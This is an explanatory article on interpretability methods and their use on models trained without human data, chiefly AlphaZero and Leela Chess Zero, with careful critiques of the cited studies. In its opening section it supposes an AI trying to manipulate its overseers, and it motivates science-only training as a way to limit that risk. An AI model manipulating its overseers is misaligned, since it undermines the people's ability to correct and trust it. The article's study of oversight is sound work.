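# Developing interpretability methods on models trained only on non-human data

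## Interpretability methods and what counts as non-human data

Interpretability research studies what neural networks compute internally. A network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Developers design the training but not the resulting computation, so they usually cannot say how their network reaches an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes one main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test those hypotheses.

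Most interpretability research now concerns language models, which learn by predicting human text. A smaller body of work studies chess engines, protein models and weather models. The same tools apply there, because a layer's output is a list of numbers whether the input is text or weather data. An AI that lacks content about people might be able to do a useful part of interpretability research if researchers can develop that part on networks that also lack such content, and if the results carry over to language models. Such a science-only AI, trained on science and engineering without data about human minds and society, would have less relevant knowledge to use if it tried to manipulate its overseers. How much human content the methods require is therefore a practical question.

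Scientists also have their own reason to interpret these networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on chess or Go may settle on solutions its developers did not anticipate. Recovering the mechanism would let people learn from the model.

### Activations, features and superposition

Take a small chess network, invented for illustration, that has learned by playing against itself. One of its layers has two neurons. For every position on the board this layer produces two numbers, and those two numbers are the layer's activation. Suppose training has given each of five facts about the position its own direction in the plane:

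| Fact about the position | Direction |
|---|---|
| King in check | (1, 0) |
| Queen attacked | (0.31, 0.95) |
| Rook trapped | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Stalemate threatened | (−0.81, −0.59) |
| Pawn about to promote | (0.31, −0.95) |

When several facts hold at once, the layer adds their directions. The next layer takes the first of the two numbers, subtracts 0.5 and replaces a negative result with zero. A positive output raises the engine's preference for moving the king. When only the king is in check, the activation is (1, 0) and the output is 0.5. When only the queen is attacked, the first number is 0.31, so the subtraction gives −0.19 and the output is 0.

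Each direction is a feature, or proposed unit of meaning. Neurons make poor units, since the first neuron responds to all five facts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they use the term superposition for representing more features than there are dimensions.

The pentagon formed by these five directions comes from an experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, with each feature absent four times out of five, the networks stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, they stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

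Superposition causes interference, which occurs when the dot product of two features' directions is not zero. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive products as the harmful ones. In the chess network, the dot product of "king in check" and "queen attacked" is 0.31. A position with only the queen attacked therefore produces a weak check signal, which the subtraction of 0.5 filters out. The filter fails when the queen is attacked and a pawn is about to promote in the same position. Those two directions add up to (0.62, 0), so the output is 0.12, which shifts the engine towards a king move although there is no check. Nobody looking at the activation alone could tell this case from a weak check. The error does little harm because the two facts rarely coincide.

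### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. To build one that detects whether a chess queen is attacked, a researcher collects several thousand positions, uses a program to label those where the queen is attacked, and fits a linear boundary between the network's activations for the two groups. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) trained linear probes at every layer of a network, without changing the network, to measure how separable the classes were at each depth.

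The probe works well on the chess network. Along the direction for an attacked queen, that feature gives 1 and no other single feature gives more than 0.31. Yet when this feature is the only active one, removing it leaves the output at 0. The information is present, but the next layer does not use it. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses about which components matter. A large enough probe could also work out whether the queen is attacked from a plain encoding of the board, so its success would reflect its own computation rather than the network's. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports this concern as the usual argument for keeping probes linear.

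### Ablation, activation patching and steering

Showing that a network uses some information requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which sets a component or feature to zero or another neutral value. Suppose the king is in check and the queen is attacked, so that the activation is (1.31, 0.95) and the output is 0.81. Zeroing the whole layer brings the output to 0. This shows that something in the layer mattered, but not which fact, because zeroing removed both. Zeroing may also produce an activation that never occurs in ordinary use.

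Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher chooses two inputs that differ in one respect, runs the model on the source input, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the destination input, overwriting one activation with its saved value. The change in output measures how much the output depends on that activation. The researcher repeats this across layers and positions.

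For the chess network, the second input could be the same position with a pawn blocking the check. The queen is still under attack, the activation is (0.31, 0.95) and the output is 0. Copying in the activation from the check position raises the output to 0.81, so that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the blocked position's activation into the check run lowers the output from 0.81 to 0, so the original activation was also necessary. The queen was under attack in both runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack affects the output.

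Sufficiency and necessity agree here only because the network has a single route to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical circuit in which a component C becomes active only if A and B both are. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong, but breaking either one breaks the result. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring either works and breaking either alone does nothing. The transformers behind current language models contain something like the second case. When researchers ablate (disable) certain components, backup components take over part of their work, so ablation can make an important component look minor. In one measurement, the backups restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

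Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation, or removes it, while the model runs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) did this to language models without changing their weights, and later work has found directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment. Steering is unreliable, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines why. Even successful steering supports only a limited conclusion. Adding twice the "queen attacked" direction to a quiet position in the chess network gives (0.62, 1.90) and an output of 0.12, which makes the engine favor king moves more. This effect is only interference at a strength the feature never reaches without steering, but an experimenter might mistake it for evidence that the network moves its king in response to attacks on the queen.

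### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and circuits

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the features without naming them beforehand. It is a second, small network that takes an activation *x*, computes a long list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as *x̂*, a sum of directions from a learned dictionary weighted by those strengths. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, training minimises

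L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term is a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks.

If the dictionary holds the five chess directions and λ is 0.1, representing the activation (1, 0) with "king in check" at strength 1 gives no error and a penalty of 0.1. Strength 0.95 gives a slightly lower total, with an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095. The penalty therefore shrinks every feature a little below its true value. Gao and colleagues avoid this by replacing the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, the best strength in this example is exactly 1.

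Neither version recovers the right features for the awkward position described earlier. The activation (0.62, 0) came from an attacked queen and an advancing pawn, each at strength 1, which would incur a penalty of 0.2. "King in check" at 0.62 reconstructs it just as exactly with a penalty of only 0.062. The loss is lower for the wrong explanation because it is sparser. Gao and colleagues mention an extreme case of the same weakness, in which an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure. Large dictionaries also lose information in practice. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

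Features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are candidates that still need to be tested by intervening on the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) patched individual features in a small language model on sentences where it had to supply the right name. Changing the model's predictions by a given amount took fewer patches with SAE features than with directions from principal component analysis.

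An SAE describes what a layer represents but not how the network computed it. A transcoder helps explain the computation by replacing an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input through a sparse list of features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed that an earlier transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's strength on the given input multiplied by the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. The dot product is the same for every input. For example, if a later chess feature reads along (1, 0), an active "king in check" feature contributes 1 and an active "queen attacked" feature contributes 0.31. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines a cross-layer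 transcoder as one that predicts contributions to all later MLP layers together.

Researchers trace such contributions backwards from an output to find a circuit, a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. They then check whether the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, and whether it omits anything important or includes anything unnecessary. A circuit that passes these checks on average can still be a poor description of what the model does on individual inputs.

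Researchers disagree about how much of a transcoder's dictionary reflects the model's own computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that features matching single neurons account for roughly half of all feature activity in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the layer's computation less well. They represented many additional interpretable concepts, but part of what a transcoder shows may be an artefact of its own training.

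### Four degrees of non-human data

Strictly defined, non-human data is training data that records no human behaviour or speech. Humans influence almost all datasets, so it is useful to sort datasets by how that influence occurs.

Data generated from rules or self-play is the least human. A chess engine that plays against itself needs the rules of the game and some randomness, and a fluid simulator needs equations and starting conditions. People invented chess and wrote down the equations, but the training set contains no records of people playing or making decisions.

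The next degree is measurements of nature that people selected. Evolution produced the sequences in a protein database and the atmosphere produced the pressures in a weather archive, but people chose what to measure and where. Laboratories favour organisms that matter to medicine or grow easily, and weather stations are densest where people live. A model may learn these selection patterns without being exposed to human reasoning. If it also trains on the written annotations in a protein database, it is learning from human text.

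A third degree consists of records of human behaviour in a narrow domain, such as online chess games. These games contain no sentences about people, but people with limited skill chose the moves, often in a hurry. Representing how weak players differ from strong ones helps a network predict those moves, and this is already a small human model, meaning a representation of how people think or choose. Such data therefore fails the strict definition of non-human data.

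The last degree is human text, which describes beliefs, motives and persuasion directly. A training set that mixes sources takes the degree of its most human source, so an engine that starts from self-play and then trains on human games belongs with models trained on online chess games.

### The model's data and the interpreter's data

These degrees describe what the studied model learned from. The person or program studying the model adds more data, which can be far more human. A probe, for example, needs labels. Code can compute the label "king in check" from the rules of chess, but the label "unsafe king" needs a chess player's judgement, and a probe trained on that player's labels will find either the player's concept or nothing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that interpreters who start from human concepts may project them onto a model that uses unfamiliar ones.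 The risk is greatest where people have no good concepts. Elhage and colleagues wanted a definition of "feature" that could include a chemical structure that a protein model has discovered but no chemist yet understands.

SAEs need no labels during training, but a person or a model has to label the features afterwards. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features by hand, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Cunningham and colleagues used automatic labelling. A language model described each feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. Applying this procedure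 to a chess engine trained only by self-play would introduce human text through the labelling model.

The data used to train an SAE also affects which features it finds. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts did.

If an interpretation is judged only by whether it seems plausible, it depends on the reader's judgement. In some domains, interpretations can instead be checked against ground truth, meaning facts known independently of the model, such as the legal moves in a game position or the measured structure of a protein. A science-only AI could use ground truth as well as a person can, but it could not use a language model to name its features, and it would have no human sense of what counts as a natural description.

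## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games or strategic advice. Its activations nevertheless contain information that matches many human chess concepts, such as material (the combined value of a side's pieces) and threats of checkmate.

### Self-play as a control

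A language model might have a human concept because the concept helps with the task so much that any capable network would develop it, or because the model picked it up from the people who wrote its training text. These explanations are hard to separate by studying language models alone. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier evidence for human concepts in neural networks had this weakness, because those networks had learned from human-generated data.

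AlphaZero serves as a control because it learned chess through self-play, without human games. Any human concept in it must have come from the game, the network's design or the training procedure. Finding one shows that a network can develop such concepts without human data, but not that language models acquired theirs the same way. Chess may also be a favourable case, since its rules make a queen more useful than a pawn.

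How far interpretability can go depends partly on whether a strong network's representations resemble human concepts. McGrath and colleagues argued in their preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), that if there were no resemblance, people would have trouble understanding even a faithful explanation of the network's decisions.

### How the probes worked

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations from a position. The network outputs a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. The search uses these outputs to decide which continuations to examine. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the game's final result. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, which has 20 layers, across one million training steps.

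McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. The "bishop pair" concept, for example, returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Some of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up scores for things like material and mobility. The team wrote another 116. The positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess. The test therefore used human concepts and positions from human games, although AlphaZero's training data contained no human play.

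For each concept *c*, they fitted a probe *g* to the activation *z* at one layer by minimising

(g(z) − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

where *w* is the list of the probe's weights. The sparsity penalty on the right makes the probe rely on a small part of the activation. Concepts with a range of values had 100,000 training positions and 30,000 test positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers balanced the two answers, which left at least 50,363 training positions. They scored numerical concepts by r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe predicts, and rescaled accuracy on yes-or-no concepts so that guessing scores zero.

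They repeated this for every layer and for a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. This produced a "what-when-where" plot for each concept, with the training step on one axis, the layer on another, and the probe's score as the height.

These plots include two of the controls a probing study needs. Layer zero is the board input, so a high score there would mean the probe could compute the concept from the board alone. Step zero is a network with random weights, so a high score there would mean the probe could find the concept once the board was spread over many more numbers, even without training the network. In many of the plots, scores were low at both layer zero and step zero. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere.

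### Which concepts the probes recovered

For many concepts, scores stayed low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose steeply across the early layers and leveled off by about layer 10. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was most readable at layer 10. The score for whether the opponent threatens mate in one kept rising through later layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Researchers have since tested look-ahead more directly by intervening on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero.

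Other concepts became harder to read from the network later in training or in its later layers. Stockfish's "threats" score became easier to read at first, then harder as AlphaZero became stronger. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers. "Imbalance", a score for unequal combinations of pieces, was readable from early layers but not from the last one.

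A falling score could mean that the network discarded the concept, encoded it in a form that a linear probe misses, or replaced it with something better. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation hints at the last possibility. Its most extreme errors included 12 positions where it rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a pending capture because separate search code follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network benefits from anticipating the capture. If this explanation from McGrath and colleagues is right, the probe looked wrong because the network represented something that the human-written label left out.

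To see how human concepts related to AlphaZero's judgement, the researchers tried to predict its expected result from those concepts alone. When they used only differences in piece counts, the fitted value of each piece relative to a pawn approached the values in chess textbooks after 128,000 training steps. When they used Stockfish's broader concepts, material and space mattered first, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained most of their weight from 32,000 steps onwards. Imbalance ended with almost no weight, which is consistent with its absence from the last layer.

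This evidence is still correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not ablate or patch the concepts. Their one check that did not depend on probes came from Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, who compared games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. He judged that the network had only a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one at 32,000. The later version won all 100 games between the two.

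AlphaZero shared concepts with human players, but its play developed differently from theirs. Early recorded human games overwhelmingly favoured one first move and later games gradually became more varied, whereas AlphaZero started with all first moves about equally likely and then narrowed its choices. Its training runs also differed from each other. For example, in one standard opening position, one run gave a particular reply a probability of 92.8 per cent and another gave it 5.5 per cent.

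McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts mainly described the network's earlier layers, leaving the main gap in its second half. They also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits activations into additive parts without labels, but could not explain most of the parts it found in later layers.

### Searching for unfamiliar concepts

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's later layers for concepts that people might not have. They published the journal version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

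Their method replaces human labels with the preferences of AlphaZero's own search. From a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates lower. The researchers assume that some concept explains the preference and that a direction *v* in activation space represents it. They look for the sparsest such direction:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t

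Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same depth of the inferior line. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Its activations are (2, 1) and then (3, 0) on the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) on the inferior line. The dot product with the direction (1, 0) is higher for the preferred line both times, by 1 and then by 2. As written, the formula also allows *v* = 0, so a solver needs an extra condition, such as a minimum margin. With a margin of 1, (1, 0) is the sparsest solution in this example.

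A single pair of lines is consistent with many directions, so the researchers added inferior lines that branch off at later moves. They ignored pairs whose lines the search rated about equally. When a plan works by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. The problem is convex, so any minimum a solver finds is the best one overall.

They first tested this approach on concepts with human labels. At layer 19, the constraints held in 99 per cent of unseen cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for strategic themes and 76 per cent for Stockfish's concepts. Steering AlphaZero along the direction for a strategic theme could also help it solve more puzzles on that theme. The steering results provide causal evidence that the earlier probing study lacked, but only for familiar concepts, not the new ones.

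To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. Most of the resulting directions were of little use, so the researchers applied two filters.

The researchers filtered the concepts for teachability, using an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, they collected prototypes, which are positions whose preferred lines satisfy the concept's inequalities. They chose a student that agreed with AlphaZero's top move on less than 20 per cent of the prototypes, trained it to imitate AlphaZero on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

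The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters, the holders of chess's highest title. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero and extracted a set of basis directions from each group of activations. A concept's novelty score is

(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

where each error measures how badly *k* basis directions reconstruct *v*. They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than two in every hundred original candidates survived both filters.

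A positive score is weak evidence that a concept is new to people. AlphaZero's network processed both groups of positions, so the score measures how well grandmaster games evoke a direction in that network. A grandmaster could fully understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

### The grandmaster study

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. The four participants were among the strongest players in the world: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

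| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen for a lasting advantage, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

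The samples are too small for these results to be strong evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four players would improve 1 time in 16, and, ignoring ties, at least eight of the ten concepts would show gains about 1 time in 18. Almost half of the total gain came from the player who started at zero and so could not do worse.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error looks too low. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence.

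The lack of a separate control group is a bigger problem. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, which guards against a systematic difference in difficulty, though with so few puzzles a chance difference could remain. Random assignment doesn't rule out priming, because after a dozen examples of AlphaZero's play, a grandmaster might simply learn to consider quiet, unnatural-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think that players of this strength already look for such moves.

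A better test would give some players random positions from AlphaZero's games, along with its solutions, and then test everyone on the same concept puzzles. The researchers ran this comparison on the student networks but not on people. The scoring may have hidden some learning, though, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second round and then chose another. The study supports the claim that strong players agree with AlphaZero more often after studying its solutions. It leaves open whether they learned 13 specific concepts and whether those concepts were new to chess. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

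### Chess960 and a model trained on human games

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, October 2025) applied similar methods to a different kind of chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. It tested whether the network's concepts would persist in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, making memorised openings useless.

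This model's training data fails the strict definition of non-human data, so the model is not a control in the way that AlphaZero is. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained it on positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish 16 provided the training targets, 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move. Unlike some other chess networks, the model did not learn to imitate human moves, but human choices determined which positions it saw. Human knowledge also entered through Stockfish 16, whose network learned from an earlier version that used human heuristics.

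Lomasov and colleagues chose six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). Their standard positions came from an existing set of 1,500 labelled puzzles. For Chess960, experts labelled 240 new positions, 40 per concept. The researchers trained three types of probe on the standard positions and tested them on both kinds. These are the results for the most accurate type, an adaptation of the method that Schut and colleagues used:

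| Concept | Standard chess (%) | Chess960 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advance | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Kingside pawn advance | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the decline as 10 to 20 per cent and attribute it to memorised patterns. Across all three probe types, however, the declines range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only four of the 18 reach 10 points. The probes had also not been trained on any Chess960 positions, which may explain part of the decline. Training the probes on Chess960 alone did not raise accuracy consistently, but 240 positions is very little data for a layer with 1,024 dimensions.

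Accuracy also fell with depth, from up to 85 per cent in early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. The pattern resembles the fading of some concepts in AlphaZero's later layers, but the study reports no baseline from an untrained network or from the raw board. Early layers stay close to the board input, so probes may score highly there partly because the concepts are easy to compute from the board. Late layers have to produce a move evaluation, and the network may discard a concept after using it.

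### Human labels and human confirmation

All of these studies examined networks using human concepts, which limited what they could find. When a probe's score is low, researchers cannot tell whether the network has nothing useful at that point or has something missing from the list of concepts. This problem is clearest in AlphaZero's later layers, where human concepts explain little of the content even though the choice of move depends on those layers.

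Searching without labels only postpones the need for human data. The optimisation and the student test need only AlphaZero, its games and an earlier checkpoint, so an AI with no data about people could run both and establish that a direction helps another network choose better moves. But it could not establish that the idea is new to people, which required a collection of grandmaster games and then the grandmasters themselves.

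The grandmasters' improvement did not reveal what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for the bishop-move concept have in common. To describe the concept, they measured its connections to human-labeled concepts and found links to "space" and "recapture".

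## Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The AlphaZero probes found human concepts in a network's activations but did not show how the network uses them to choose a move. Researchers have studied that question in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine based on AlphaZero. Strong human players often choose a move by looking ahead, working out what to play after the opponent's reply. Researchers disagree about whether Leela's neural network has also learned to look ahead or only recognises patterns in the current position.

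### The policy network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies Leela's policy network without any search. This network takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move. It learned from machine play, not human games, by imitating searches that an earlier Leela model had run. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

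Leela is a transformer, like current language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of words or parts of words. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and at every layer each square has an activation of 768 numbers. Squares exchange information through 360 attention heads. Each head gives every ordered pair of squares an attention weight, which sets how much information passes from one to the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these weights.

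The last stage of the network scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might similarly store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White's only winning move is knight to g6, which gives check. Black must capture the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the file in front of Black's king on h8, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's checkmate is the third move. If Leela looks ahead, it should store information about that move at h4, and that information should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

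### Choosing the data with a weaker network

Leela can solve easy puzzles without looking ahead, so the researchers needed hard ones. They started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had generated automatically from human games, and filtered them using a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded any puzzle in which the weak network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent, because if Leela failed a puzzle, they would not know which line to look for. Finally, the opponent's reply had to be obvious, meaning that the weak network gave it at least 50 per cent. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent.

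Lichess also publishes difficulty ratings based on people's attempts at each puzzle. Filtering with the weak network made these unnecessary, and the same method would work in a domain without human ratings. Jenner describes the filter's effect in a 2024 LessWrong post, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The results were noisy and the effects often small until the easy puzzles were discarded, which immediately made the results cleaner. He thinks the technique could be useful well beyond chess, because explaining a model's behavior on the remaining inputs amounts to explaining how it outperforms a weaker model.

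The researchers also used the weak network to choose corrupted positions for activation patching. Pairing each puzzle with a random other puzzle made too many parts of Leela's network seem important, so they wanted a corrupted position that differed from the original in one small but decisive way. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. The researchers kept variants that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10 per cent while barely affecting the weak network's output, then chose the one that changed that output least.

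In the example, the corrupted position differs at h6. That square lies between h4 and the black king, so a piece there would block the rook's later check.

The filter also skewed the sample towards puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece there. These puzzles made up 47 per cent of the sample before filtering and 83 per cent after. Most of the effects that Jenner and colleagues report are much stronger in these puzzles than in the others.

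### From the third move back to the first

The researchers patched one square at a time, in one layer, from the corrupted position into the original. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. In the example, patching h6 had the largest effect in early layers, h4 in middle layers and g6 in late layers. The effects of h6 and g6 follow from the set-up, since the two inputs differ at h6 and the network's answer is read from g6, but the effect of h4 does not.

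The pattern held across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For a demanding comparison, the researchers took whichever of the 61 remaining squares had the largest effect in each puzzle, and the average drop was 0.55.

Some part of the network must then move the information from h4 to g6. When the researchers patched attention heads one at a time, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that passes information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, while setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a smaller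 effect. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, however, the other 4,095 weights matter more. L12H12 may therefore specialise in sacrifices, where the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved.

Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue past the third move, they blocked information leaving that move's target square in the heads for the piece making the move. If a rook would land on h4, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from h4. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

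The last experiment was a probe. For every square *y*, it computes the score

(U*h*ᵧ) · (V*h*₁)

where *h*ᵧ is the activation on that square, *h*₁ is the activation on the first move's target square, and U and V are learned matrices. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction for the third move's target. This copies the way an attention head computes its weights. After layer 12 the probe was right 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

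In the podcast interview *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner put less weight on the probe than on the interventions. He said that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the direction it found often ruined Leela's play, but so did random changes of similar size. The team also failed to make Leela choose a different move by adding a direction from the probe. The interventions have causal effects, but connecting those effects to look-ahead takes an argument. Some puzzles showed no effect even after filtering.

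### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same tools to longer lines in the same network. Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land, numbering the squares in order of first appearance. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. If all three landed on different squares, it would be a 123 puzzle.

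The importance of particular heads and squares depended heavily on the type of puzzle. L12H12 was the most important head in puzzles of type 112, but no single head had a strong effect in types 122 and 123. The fifth move's square mattered a great deal in type 11223, moderately in type 11234 and hardly at all in type 11233. L12H12 was more active when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, was more active in longer lines that did not.

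L12H12 responds most when the first two of three consecutive moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one. This holds whether the three are moves one to three, three to five, or five to seven. Cruz infers that Leela reuses a mechanism at different depths instead of learning a separate rule for each. His evidence is weakest for the seventh move (the solver's fourth), where the probe's accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network.

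Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line. Jenner and colleagues had tested only puzzles with a single best line, so they call what they found look-ahead rather than search, which would involve comparing lines. Cruz found 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Corrupting the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. Jenner told Filan that he had seen something similar in a few puzzles he set up by hand. When Leela had two ways to begin a mating attack, disrupting one left its evaluation high, but disrupting both made the evaluation collapse. He did not test this systematically because such puzzles are hard to find automatically.

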